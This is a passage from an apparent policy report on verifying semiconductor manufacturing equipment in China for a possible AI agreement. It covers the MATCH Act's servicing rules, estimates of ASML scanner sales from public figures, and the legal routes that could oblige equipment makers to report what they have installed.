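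On 4 December Sjoerdsma confirmed that, despite the softer servicing rule, the Dutch government still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to resist its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Dutch cabinet has also written to Congress. ASML could face penalties from China as well. In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

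### The case for ending service

Backers of the MATCH Act want to make China's chipmaking tools harder to run. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It argues that DUV scanners need constant servicing from the engineers who build them, and that ending that servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years, which it thinks no other policy could do.

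A ban on new sales alone would come late. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and calls servicing the critical remaining lever. The backers also argue for fairness, since American companies gave up servicing work in 2022 on the assumption that allied companies would soon have to do the same. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied toolmaker's income.

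Not knowing where a scanner is matters much less if it no longer works, because it can't make AI chips.

That answer depends on the machines stopping, and the forecasts vary. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+ expects the share of working chips to start falling within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers would stay and could keep fixing the same machines for higher pay. Parts would be the bigger problem. A scanner's laser wears out, and the usual replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan, though Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute.

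Chinese fabs have worked under the American ban for four years, which gives some evidence of how fabs cope without service. SMIC is still making AI processors for Huawei, though only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry insiders cited in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. So losing service from three of the five companies didn't stop production. But ASML and Tokyo Electron kept working in those fabs throughout, and Chinese companies can replace American etch and deposition tools far more easily than scanners. A ban on servicing scanners would probably hurt much more.

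### What the ban would do to the records

Suppose 100 ASML scanners are in the restricted Chinese fabs. Today ASML could probably find out within weeks how many work. Two years after a complete ban on servicing, the number might be 10 or 90, and ASML's records would still list all 100 at their old addresses. An estimate of China's AI chip output based on those records could be ten times too high.

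ASML would still know the serial number and model of every scanner it had delivered, so its list would remain a good upper limit on the number of ASML scanners at those sites, apart from any that arrived through brokers. But its information about where each machine is and whether it runs would go out of date. Coating tracks usually connect directly to scanners, so Tokyo Electron's service records for tracks are a useful check on ASML's scanner records. The track records would also go out of date, because the bill would restrict Tokyo Electron's service in the same fabs.

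If ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China, a Chinese company might end up with the best record of them. In the Hindustan Times article, a pseudonymous lithography specialist called Lithos Graphein predicts that the tools would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be scanner maker. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. The Chinese government would have far more influence over it than over ASML, and dismantled scanners would be much harder to count.

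A complete ban would help verification if it shut the machines down, but hurt it if they kept running unseen. Etch and deposition tools seem more likely to keep running unseen, while either outcome is possible for scanners.

The licence rule in the December version could be better for the records than either a ban or the present arrangement. To get a licence, ASML would presumably have to tell the US government which fab it wanted to visit and which machines it would work on. Over time, the applications would give the government a dated record of scanners in China's advanced fabs. Washington would have to grant a good share of them, because a refusal would produce one entry and no later ones. Some fabs might also turn to local engineers to stay out of the US record.

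The bills' backers would lose very little by exempting checks on a tool's location and status. As introduced, the bills count remote diagnosis as servicing, so ASML would need a licence to study a scanner's logs for faults. The definition doesn't make clear whether ASML would also need one just to receive a daily signal with a serial number. An AI agreement with China could go further and allow servicing only for tools that the fab had declared. A fab that hid a scanner would then have to run it without ASML's parts or engineers.

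### Machines the five never sold

Even perfect records from the five companies would leave out Chinese-made tools. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times article reports. A higher estimate, that Chinese-made tools are 35% of the equipment in Chinese fabs, also circulated in 2026. The two estimates don't fit together well, because if Chinese companies made less than a tenth of the tools that fabs bought in 2021, their share of all installed tools should be lower than their share of 2026 purchases.

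How much the five companies' lists miss depends heavily on the type of tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etch and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and Chinese companies would struggle to build enough of them quickly. A list of etch tools from Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron could therefore miss many of the etch tools in a new Chinese fab.

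In lithography, the gap in the records is still small. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* estimates that China can make about five DUV machines a year, compared with the 343 it had imported from ASML by early 2026. Chinese plans reportedly call for about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If all 25 worked, they would equal about 7% of the imported fleet. They may not all work well, since Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that an immersion scanner from SMEE, the main Chinese lithography company, was in use in production. ASML's records should cover nearly all the scanners that matter for the next year or two, but a ten-year agreement could not rely on that.

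Chinese makers could report the same information as the five, such as serial numbers, sites and service visits. Their reports would fill the gap in the etch and deposition lists and record the first Chinese scanners as they left the factory. The House bill as introduced names ten Chinese equipment makers, including SMEE, NAURA and AMEC, among the firms alleged to be helping to produce advanced chips. Those ten could be a starting list of who would have to report, although the list was drawn up with hostile intent.

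Chinese toolmakers' reports would be a weaker check on a Chinese fab than ASML's, because the Chinese government can tell both the toolmaker and the fab to lie in the same way. Matching lists could mean either that both were honest or that they had coordinated. Comparing the lists would still catch careless omissions and force a cheat to involve more people. American fabs pose the same problem, because the US government has power over them and over Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. In both countries, foreign suppliers' records are the best check.

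Foreign suppliers' sales records may also help in checking Chinese-made tools, if those tools contain imported components. A scanner needs a laser and precision optics, and an etch tool needs power generators and a chuck that holds the wafer by static electricity. If Chinese toolmakers import any of these, the exporters' sales give a loose but independent upper limit on how many tools they can build. Baumgartner's April text recommends that officials consider export controls on these components. If the controls worked, Chinese toolmakers would build fewer tools for a while, but they would also have more reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, whose sales records would be no more independent than the toolmakers' own.

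## What published sales figures can show

The equipment makers keep their installed-base records private but publish sales figures for investors. Anyone could compare those figures with a fab's declaration without a new law or a company's permission. All five break down their revenue by region. ASML also gives the number of machines of each type it sold, so outsiders can count scanners far better than they can count any other important tool.

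### From revenue to machines

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of machines in a country because machines differ widely in price. ASML (2025) reported €21.8 billion of system sales for 2024, split by type of machine and by region, along with the number of machines sold. Dividing revenue by units sold gives a rough average price for each type.

| Type | Sold in 2024 | Average price | Machines per €1 billion |
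|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | €190 million | 5 |
| Immersion DUV | 129 | €74 million | 13 |
| Dry ArF | 28 | €31 million | 32 |
| KrF | 152 | €13 million | 78 |
| i-line | 65 | €7 million | 150 |
| Measurement and inspection | 165 | €4 million | 255 |

Dry ArF scanners use the same light as immersion scanners but no water. KrF and i-line scanners are also dry but use longer wavelengths to print coarser layers. Prices are least certain for the cheaper types, because ASML rounds each type's share of revenue to a whole percentage.

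China accounted for 41% of system sales that year, or about €8.9 billion. At these prices, Chinese fabs could have bought 120 immersion scanners if they bought nothing else. If they had also bought every dry scanner and every measurement and inspection machine that ASML sold worldwide, they could still have afforded about 68 immersion scanners. The revenue figure alone therefore puts China's purchases of immersion scanners between roughly 70 and 120.

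Outsiders can't work out even that range for the other four companies, because doing so requires unit totals like those ASML publishes. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Lam received $3.7 billion from currently restricted Chinese companies in its 2024 financial year, which was 59% of its Chinese revenue. Its total Chinese revenue was therefore about $6.3 billion, enough to buy about 1,250 tools at an average price of $5 million, or half as many at $10 million. Both prices are invented for illustration, and some of the revenue came from parts and upgrades.

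Revenue figures often include work on machines that a fab already has. For 2024, the committee puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 36%, while ASML puts it at 41%. The figures probably differ because ASML's is a share of system sales, while the committee's appears to be a share of all sales, including service and upgrades. If so, Chinese customers paid ASML about €10.2 billion in total, including roughly €1.25 billion for service and upgrades. That fits the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ says people usually cite for ASML's service revenue in China.

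ASML assigns each system sale to the place where it ships the machine. If a South Korean chipmaker buys a scanner for a fab in China, ASML counts it as a sale to China. A company that used the customer's billing address would count it as a sale to South Korea, so a checker would have to know each company's rule before adding up their figures.

The companies' financial years cause a similar problem. Four of the five had closed their 2024 financial year by December 2024, so a tool delivered that November would be in the 2024 accounts if ASML sold it and in the 2025 accounts if one of the others did. A fab's declaration would give a delivery date for each tool, and a checker would have to match that date to the maker's financial year.

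### One company's sales in one year

ASML's 2025 sales can be counted in several ways. Its two totals are 535 systems and 327 lithography systems, and ASML (2026) reports that 300 of the 327 were new and 27 were used.

The trend also depends on which systems are counted. Between 2024 and 2025, ASML's sales of all systems fell by 8%, from 583 to 535, while sales of lithography systems fell by 22%, from 418 to 327. Sales of immersion scanners rose slightly, from 129 to the 131 that Tom's Hardware reports. System revenue rose by 12%, mainly because sales shifted from cheap machines to EUV and immersion scanners. Chipmakers added more advanced capacity in 2025 than in 2024, though someone who saw only the lithography total could easily conclude the opposite.

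Adding up several years of sales can count a resold machine twice. A scanner that ASML sold new in 2015 and resold in 2024, for example, appears in both years' totals. Used systems made up 8–9% of ASML's lithography sales in 2022, 2024 and 2025. An estimate of the world's fleet should therefore leave out used sales, but an estimate of how many machines arrived in a particular country should include them, since a used scanner may well have come from abroad.

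Like Lam's shipments to Japan, some of ASML's machines reach a fab well before they count as sold. To deliver faster, ASML sometimes skips part of the testing at its own factory, finishes it at the customer's site, and records the sale only then. ASML (2023) reported that these fast shipments moved about €3.1 billion of revenue from 2022 into 2023. On its results call, ASML (2023) said it had shipped 54 EUV scanners in 2022 and counted 40 as sold. A fab that truthfully declared that a scanner arrived in December 2022 could therefore seem to contradict ASML's sales figures for that year.

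### How many machines China bought

The best public evidence for a single country comes from the House committee, which used data from the companies to calculate China's share of ASML's lithography machine sales for 2022 to 2024, by number rather than value. Multiplying those shares by ASML's worldwide totals gives the number of machines sold to China.

| Year | Lithography systems sold worldwide | China's share | China's purchases | Immersion scanners sold worldwide | China's share | China's purchases |
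|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 345 | 29% | 100 | – | 26% | 17–34 |
| 2023 | 449 | 44% | 198 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 418 | 59% | 247 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| Total | 1,212 | – | 545 | – | – | 163–180 |

Rounding makes little difference. A share rounded to the nearest whole percentage could be off by up to half a point, or about two machines a year in the lithography column. The worldwide immersion totals for 2023 and 2024 are so small that only one whole number of machines fits each share. For example, 56 out of 125 rounds to 45%, but 55 rounds to 44% and 57 to 46%.

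The immersion range for 2022 comes from the committee's other shares, which give China 26% of immersion scanners, 36% of dry scanners and 29% of all lithography systems. ASML counted 40 EUV scanners as sold that year, which leaves 305 immersion and dry machines. Every split of those 305 between immersion and dry that fits all three rounded shares gives China between 17 and 34 immersion scanners. ASML's worldwide immersion total for 2022 would narrow that range.

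Revenue provides a check on the unit estimates. At average prices, the 90 immersion scanners and about 157 dry scanners that China bought in 2024 would have cost about €8.8 billion, compared with the €8.9 billion implied by ASML's regional figures. For 2023, the same calculation gives about €5.8 billion, compared with €6.4 billion. Measurement and inspection machines could explain part of that gap, and Chinese buyers may also have chosen more expensive immersion models than the average customer.

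The committee's account of Chinese orders supports that last explanation. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i then fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If deliveries followed the same pattern and nearly all of the 90 scanners delivered in 2024 were 1980i models, then a little over 30 of the 56 delivered in 2023 were too, and the other 20 to 25 would be newer models. This estimate is rough because a scanner may arrive a year or more after it is ordered.

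Shares by value are easy to mistake for shares by number. ASML's slides give 41% as China's share of its 2024 system sales by value, but Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of units. Applied to 418 lithography systems, 41% would give 171 machines, 76 fewer than the committee's figure. No fixed ratio converts one kind of share into the other. Counterpoint Research puts China's share of system sales by value at 15% in 2022 and 29% in 2023, while its share by number was 29% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. The share by number was nearly twice the share by value in 2022 but only about 1.4 times as large in 2024.

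The committee's full-year data end in 2024, so an estimate for 2025 has to use revenue again. Finviz, a financial-data site, puts China's share of ASML's system sales that year at 33%, or about €8.1 billion. The method that gave 70 to 120 immersion scanners for 2024 gives 70 to 100 for 2025. The actual number for 2024 was 90, which is some reason to trust the method. Later figures will be harder to use. ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026) reports sales of 79 lithography systems worldwide in the first quarter, against 77 a year earlier, but that total doesn't show how many went to China. According to MarketBeat, ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its net sales in 2026. Net sales include services, so comparing that share directly with the 33% would exaggerate the fall.

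None of these sums gives the number of machines now in China. They leave out everything ASML delivered before 2022, scanners from Nikon, Canon and Chinese makers, and used machines that brokers brought in. They also don't subtract machines that owners have scrapped, stripped for parts or sold abroad.

### How many machines are in China

Published estimates of the Chinese fleet range from about 300 machines to about 1,400, mainly because they count different things. The largest comes from an interview in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) with Shen Bo, ASML's head in China, who said that by the end of 2023 the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology (measurement) machines there since its first delivery in 1988. Because the figure came from ASML, it is good evidence of the total ever installed, but some of the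 machines must be long gone. Shen didn't say how many of the 1,400 were scanners.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) relayed the same interview through DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, and reported that China would have 600 DUV machines by the end of 2025. That was a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 was the number of DUV machines it aimed to be able to build each year for customers worldwide by 2025 or 2026. ASML had already given reporters this target that January, when it put its capacity at 375 DUV systems a year. The target was for capacity rather than sales, and ASML sold only 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025.

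The mistranslation may also explain why Tom's Hardware presumed that China had fewer than 600 lithography machines in late 2023, since it implied that the fleet would only reach 600 two years later. Without it, there is little basis for that limit. China bought about 300 lithography machines from ASML in 2022 and 2023 alone, and ASML had been selling there for more than 30 years before that.

The estimates from 2026 are much smaller. IO+, drawing on the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, but it doesn't explain how they were counted. That would be far too low for a count of all DUV machines, because China bought about 445 lithography machines from ASML in 2023 and 2024, none of them EUV scanners.

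The figure is much more believable as a count of immersion scanners. By the estimates above, China bought roughly 230 to 280 of them from 2022 to 2025, so a few dozen older or newer ones would take the total past 300.

Alternatively, the 300 may be only the recent purchases. IO+ mentions them just after reporting that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Dividing that sum by 300 gives about $43 million per machine, close to the average price of ASML's DUV machines of all types. But then the estimate would leave out every machine bought before 2024. The $13 billion figure also looks low, because ASML's regional figures imply that China spent about €17 billion on ASML's systems in 2024 and 2025.

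A figure of "at least 340" DUV machines also circulated in 2026. It is probably rounded from the 343 that VietTimes says China had imported from ASML by early that year, but the original source of the count is unclear. Like the figure of 300, it is too low for all DUV machines but plausible for immersion scanners alone. A treaty body that took either number as China's whole DUV fleet could accept a declaration that left out hundreds of dry scanners.

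### What an outsider can check

Public figures would be enough to catch a large omission of immersion scanners in China. Suppose China declared each scanner with its year of arrival and listed only 120 arrivals in 2023 and 2024. The committee's shares imply 146. Deliveries around New Year might explain a few of the missing 26, but China would have to account for the rest. EUV scanners are even simpler to check, since ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024.

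Outsiders can check much less for countries whose share of ASML's machines Congress didn't publish. Taiwan accounted for 11% of ASML's system sales in 2024, about €2.4 billion, which would have paid for at most 13 EUV scanners. To catch a fab that declares too few, a checker needs a minimum, and here the minimum is zero, because the same money could have bought 32 immersion scanners instead.

For etch and deposition tools, commercial analysts may be the best outside source. TechInsights' *SEMI Equipment Units by OEM* (2025) gives subscribers the number of machines that the top equipment makers ship each year, by type of tool. Its public summary mentions lithography, etch, deposition, cleaning and several other categories, but no breakdown by country. Such totals could show whether the world's declarations were roughly complete as a whole, but not which country's tools were missing.

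These figures don't show how many machines each fab has. If a chipmaker declares scanners at the wrong one of its sites, the national total doesn't change. If it leaves out six scanners, they are about 2% of a fleet of 300, well within the uncertainty about old purchases and retired machines. The committee named some of the buyers, and five restricted Chinese companies, including SMIC and YMTC, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five equipment makers. But it didn't publish how many machines each company bought. It published only a total of $2.98 billion for ASML's 2024 sales to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions. At average prices, that would have bought at most about 35 immersion scanners, in an unknown number of fabs.

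## How equipment makers could be obliged to report

All five equipment makers have already given unpublished sales records to a government body without a court order or subpoena. In November 2024 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to each company with questions about its business in China, and the committee's October 2025 report relies heavily on the answers. An AI agreement would need more detailed records than the committee asked for, supplied regularly, and getting them would probably require a legal duty to report.

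### What the companies gave Congress

In its letter to KLA, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked for the company's Chinese revenue since its 2022 financial year, with separate totals for sales under US export licences, to state-owned buyers and to companies on any of three US restriction lists. It also asked for KLA's 30 largest Chinese customers and for every US export licence application since January 2021, with the name of the end user. The committee also wanted to know how many machines of each model KLA had shipped to China each year, and the most advanced process each model could handle.

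The model counts go well beyond what the companies publish. ASML's answer should give the exact number of immersion scanners it has shipped to China since 2021, which outsiders have to estimate from the percentages the committee released. But the letter didn't ask for serial numbers or addresses, so even complete answers wouldn't show which fab had which machine.

Lam said it couldn't meet the first deadline, 1 December 2024, and then missed an extended deadline of 19 December, according to Chang (2025), in *Lam Research faces scrutiny as US government probes China sales*. The House Select Committee on the CCP publicly rebuked Lam in February, in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). Chang reports that the committee also set a new deadline of 21 February and warned of enforcement. By the committee's account, all five companies cooperated in the end. The inquiry took 11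 months, which would be too slow for a treaty body that wanted new lists every three months.

The House Select Committee on the CCP used the answers to calculate that Chinese customers' spending with the five companies rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 total. Companies that were under US restrictions by February 2025 provided 45% of the Chinese revenue of four of the five makers over the three years.

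The licence data covered applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates. One equipment maker filed 196 applications between January 2021 and December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without a decision and still had 32 pending. Another maker filed 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied 5. The data didn't include which machines the licences covered, so a checker couldn't use it to test a fab's declaration.

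The committee's totals have other limits:

- It assumed that the companies' figures were accurate and didn't audit them.
- Besides mixing the companies' different financial years, it scaled up part-year figures for 2025 to full years.
- It converted euros and yen at a single rate for every year. It used $1.14 to the euro, which averaged about $1.08 in 2024, so ASML's dollar figures for that year are roughly 5% too high.
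- Applied Materials used a list of restricted companies from November 2024 and left out their affiliates. The other four used a list from February 2025 and included them. The committee therefore had to leave Applied out of the 45% figure.

A note in the report also says that the American companies' sales to buyers already under restrictions grew by 16% in two years, while the main text says they fell by 56%. The note probably swaps the committee's two definitions of a restricted buyer.

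Any agreement that let each company decide who counts as a customer would have the same problem as Applied's figures. Four of the five equipment makers had CXMT among their main Chinese customers, and all five had its sister company, Changxin Jidian. The two companies have the same ultimate owner and support each other's work, but only CXMT was under US restrictions. If makers reported only the buyer, a machine that both companies used could be listed under either one. Reports should therefore identify the building, using one list of sites for all makers.

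### Legal routes to a duty

Several existing laws could give a government more than the committee got, and a treaty could create a new duty.

| Route | Who would report | Tools and countries covered | Machines already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on export licences | The company applying for the licence | Tools that need a licence for that destination | Only if the condition asks for them |
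| US notices for restricted fabs | Exporters using one licence exception | Less sensitive tools, certain listed fabs | None from before December 2024 |
| US industry survey | Almost any company with a US presence | Any that BIS can link to US industry | Yes |
| EU export records | Exporters in the EU | Dual-use goods leaving the EU | About five years of exports |
| Japanese trade law | Anyone who has made a transaction covered by the law | Mainly exports that Japan controls | Yes, for covered transactions |
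| Treaty clause | Every maker in a member state | Whatever the treaty names, worldwide | Yes, if the treaty says so |

### Conditions on export licences

A government that licenses an export can attach conditions to the licence. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could use such conditions to make exporters of AI chips check where the chips end up, partly as practice for future AI agreements. This approach would suit chipmaking tools better, since a fab stays in contact with the company that services its scanner, while AI chips often pass through distributors and resellers.

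A licence condition normally covers the machines in the licensed shipment, but a government could refuse to license a new scanner for a chipmaker until ASML had listed every scanner it had ever delivered to that chipmaker. That would cover past sales without a new law, but only for customers who still wanted to buy.

The condition could bind the fab as well. BIS issues some licences to fabs instead of their suppliers, and those fabs must pass on the relevant terms to the companies that ship to them. One licence could therefore require the fab to declare its machines and the supplier to report what it delivered. But the US government would receive both lists, which a rival government might not accept.

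Licence conditions can cover only sales that need licences. An American fab buying etch tools from an American company doesn't need an export licence, and neither do many sales to friendly countries. An agreement that covered Chinese fabs in detail and American ones hardly at all would be difficult to negotiate. A government that refuses every application also has no licences to attach conditions to.

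### Notices for restricted fabs

The United States already has a reporting duty close to what an agreement would need. In December 2024 BIS created a licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF). It lets exporters ship certain equipment without a licence to certain fabs on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that US export controls restrict, as long as those fabs aren't making advanced chips (BIS, 2024). In return, the exporter has to report on each sale.

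BIS's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication "Facility" (RFF)* requires the exporter to notify BIS 45 days before shipment, giving the buyer's name and address, a description of the goods, the price and the expected shipping date. Within 30 days of installing a machine, the exporter must report the installation date, again with the name and address. Every February, until at least five years after it last services the machine, it must confirm that the machine isn't being used to make advanced chips. If it learns that the fab has switched to advanced chips, it has one business day to tell BIS.

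These reports cover a machine from before it leaves the factory until years after its last repair. Exports under the exception also have their own code in US customs filings, so BIS can check the exporter's notices against a second record. Exporters don't have to include a serial number in the notices, but a checker would need one to match a machine with one line of a fab's declaration.

More seriously, RFF leaves out the tools that matter most for AI chips. According to the House committee, the exception excludes four categories of controlled equipment, two of which include etch and deposition tools and ASML's NXT:1980i scanner. It also doesn't cover equipment shipped before it took effect.

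The committee recommends similar notices from every exporter of chipmaking equipment that may still go to China. BIS wouldn't need a new form, but it would have more notices to review. Avellar and Grunewald say that a small budget and outdated technology already limit its enforcement, although the administration has requested $450 million for it for the 2027 financial year.

### Inspections and location tracking

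The House committee also recommends that BIS make equipment makers routinely inspect their customers' fabs to check that the machines are used only for permitted production. A maker's engineers know the machines and often visit anyway, so they could read serial numbers with little extra effort. Checking what a fab produces is much more intrusive, because an engineer would have to look at the customer's recipes or wafers. Customers might respond by keeping the engineers away, and the maker would then know less than before.

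Engineers could also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling AI servers to China and leaving non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A fake scanner would be much harder to pass off, since an engineer could ask to see it expose a wafer. A false serial plate on a real scanner is more plausible, and it could make a newer model pass for an older one.

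The committee suggests putting location tracking technology in "appropriate" equipment so that makers could check locations continually. They would report them to BIS only when they suspected a violation. A treaty would need regular reports, because a checker has to compare the makers' records with the fabs' declarations before knowing whether anything is wrong.

One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under one millisecond means the chip is less than 100 kilometres away. The same test could detect that a scanner had moved from Shanghai to Shenzhen, but not that it had moved from an older fab to an advanced one across the road. To detect a move like that, the equipment maker would still need an engineer's visit or a signal tied to the building.

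### Compulsory surveys

The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, probably gives the American government its best existing way to get a full list. Under section 705, BIS can require information from any person for studies of US industry, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power isn't limited to recent sales, so BIS could ask Lam for every tool it had ever delivered. If a survey asks for specific items, a company that gives totals instead hasn't complied, so Lam couldn't answer with a count of chambers.

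BIS uses this power regularly. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The Commerce Department has a general clearance for such surveys, most of which ask about topics such as supply chains, production and export controls. A typical survey also has a section on capital equipment, so BIS could use the same power to ask fabs in the United States which machines they own. It could then collect both the fabs' and the equipment makers' lists for American sites.

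A company may be exempt if it has no physical presence in the United States. ASML and Tokyo Electron both have American subsidiaries, so they couldn't claim that exemption outright. But it's very unclear whether BIS could make an American subsidiary produce records that its parent keeps in the Netherlands or Japan. The Dutch government, which is already fighting the MATCH Act's reach over ASML, would probably object.

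Section 705 also has limits that matter for a treaty. The survey must serve a study of US industry and national defence, so BIS would have to explain why it needed a list of machines in China. The effect of Chinese fabs on American competitiveness might be a sufficient reason. BIS must also keep the answers confidential unless a senior official decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and officials who break that rule can go to prison. The rule should reassure companies, but it would stop BIS from simply forwarding their lists to an international body.

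The third limit is that the power is temporary. It isn't among the few permanent parts of the Act listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress extended the Act's expiring powers in a stopgap spending law in September 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The extension apparently lasts only until 11 December. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the powers for five years.

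### Dutch, EU and Japanese powers

The Netherlands and Japan matter more than the United States for checking China's scanners, because ASML is based in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, requires exporters to record the goods, quantity, date, recipient and, where known, end user of each export. Exporters must keep these records for at least five years after the end of the year of export and give them to the national authority on request.

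If an agreement took effect in 2027, this rule would guarantee records only from 2022 onwards, although ASML has been selling machines in China for decades. The company surely keeps older files for its own use, but the Dutch government would need another legal basis to demand them, and some older scanners weren't subject to Dutch licensing when ASML sold them. The regulation also doesn't treat a scanner sent from the Netherlands to a fab in Ireland or Germany as an export, because the scanner stays in the EU.

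The EU Chips Act of 2023 also lets the European Commission demand information from companies in the chip supply chain, but only after the EU has declared a supply crisis, so a treaty couldn't rely on that for routine reports.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act may cover older sales than the EU regulation does. The government can require a report from anyone who carries out, or has carried out, a transaction covered by the Act, and it can inspect their premises. Since 2023 Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and officials could most easily ask about Tokyo Electron's sales of those tools. But the power exists to enforce the Act, so it might not allow officials to demand records of every simple cleaning tool sold in the 1990s.

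Each of these laws has a purpose other than verifying an AI agreement, and none gives officials a clear right to pass the records to another country. Officials could probably use them to compile a one-off list of recent machines, but not a permanent register.

### A clause that each country puts into law

A treaty could oblige each member state to make the companies in its territory report, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical companies. Each member sets up a national authority and passes laws that require these companies to declare certain activities, and the government sends the declarations to the convention's international organisation in The Hague. In the United States, BIS, which licenses Lam's exports, already collects these declarations.

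A clause like this could cover every maker in a member state, including Chinese ones, and every machine they had delivered anywhere, and it could require them to list old sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have US agencies list the controlled types of equipment and the restricted fabs every year, and the catalogue could build on those lists.

Under an AI agreement, passing national laws that require reporting could take years, which would give a fab plenty of time to move machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law to carry it out until late 1998, and American companies didn't file their first industrial declarations until 2000. Member states could cover the gap with the powers they already have. While legislatures worked on the permanent laws, BIS could survey equipment makers, and the Dutch and Japanese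 governments could ask for recent export records.

### Confidentiality and competition law

Fabs commonly make their suppliers promise to keep information about the fabs' equipment secret. In the United States, such a promise wouldn't excuse a company from answering BIS, because under BIS's survey rules the legal duty to respond overrides any private agreement. Other countries could write the same rule into their laws. The treaty could also exclude prices, recipes and wafer counts from the reports.

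A fab covered by the agreement would have to declare the same machines itself, so an honest fab would lose little if the equipment maker reported them too. Fabs that make only car chips or sensors have stronger grounds to object, because their suppliers would report on them even though they would gain nothing from the agreement. The clause could spare many of them by covering only tools for 300-millimetre wafers, the large size that all advanced fabs use. The House committee proposes the same threshold for export controls and says it would be "virtually impossible to design around". The threshold would still cover many ordinary fabs, because chipmakers also widely use these wafers for older chips.

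If Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron showed one another who had bought which etch tools, they could use the lists to divide up customers, and competition regulators could treat the exchange as illegal. The companies can avoid this by filing separately with a public authority that never shows one company's list to another. The authority also has to avoid publishing totals that reveal a company's sales. For example, if it announced the number of etch tools in a city whose only fab buys them from two suppliers, each supplier could subtract its own machines and learn how many the other had sold there.

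### China's rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. A service log in ASML's Shanghai office could fall under that rule if the Dutch government used it to investigate a violation. China's 2026 decrees against complying with foreign sanctions also pose a risk. A duty to report isn't a sanction, but a Chinese fab could argue that a supplier had broken a confidentiality clause to help enforce one, particularly if the report went to an office such as BIS.

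If China joined the agreement, it could authorize the reports in its own law. The treaty should require it to do so before the first deadline, so that companies don't have to choose between breaking the treaty and breaking Chinese law.

Even if China did not take part, the companies could still report what their head offices know from sales files and, at Tokyo Electron, the central service database. Data already abroad does not seem to be covered by the wording of the 2021 law, though it may have left China under conditions that limit its use. The companies' Chinese employees would be at the greatest risk, so an agreement should allow the head office to prepare and sign the reports without them. The five companies gave the House committee the names of their largest Chinese customers, but that was before the 2026 decrees, so they may be more cautious next time.

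### Losing business to makers who don't report

A company that has to report on its customers may lose some of them to one that doesn't. American export controls give some evidence of how this could happen. Between 2022 and 2024, as the United States restricted more Chinese chipmakers, the three American companies' sales to buyers already under restrictions fell by 56%, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled. In 2024 Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American companies, sold such buyers $1.23 billion of equipment, while the three American companies together sold them $786 million.

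A reporting duty would be much milder than a licensing requirement, so it should reduce sales less. The effect would also depend on the tool. A chipmaker that wants an EUV scanner has to buy it from ASML, whether or not ASML reports the sale, but one that wants an etch tool could buy from a Chinese supplier, and might prefer a supplier that kept its purchases private.

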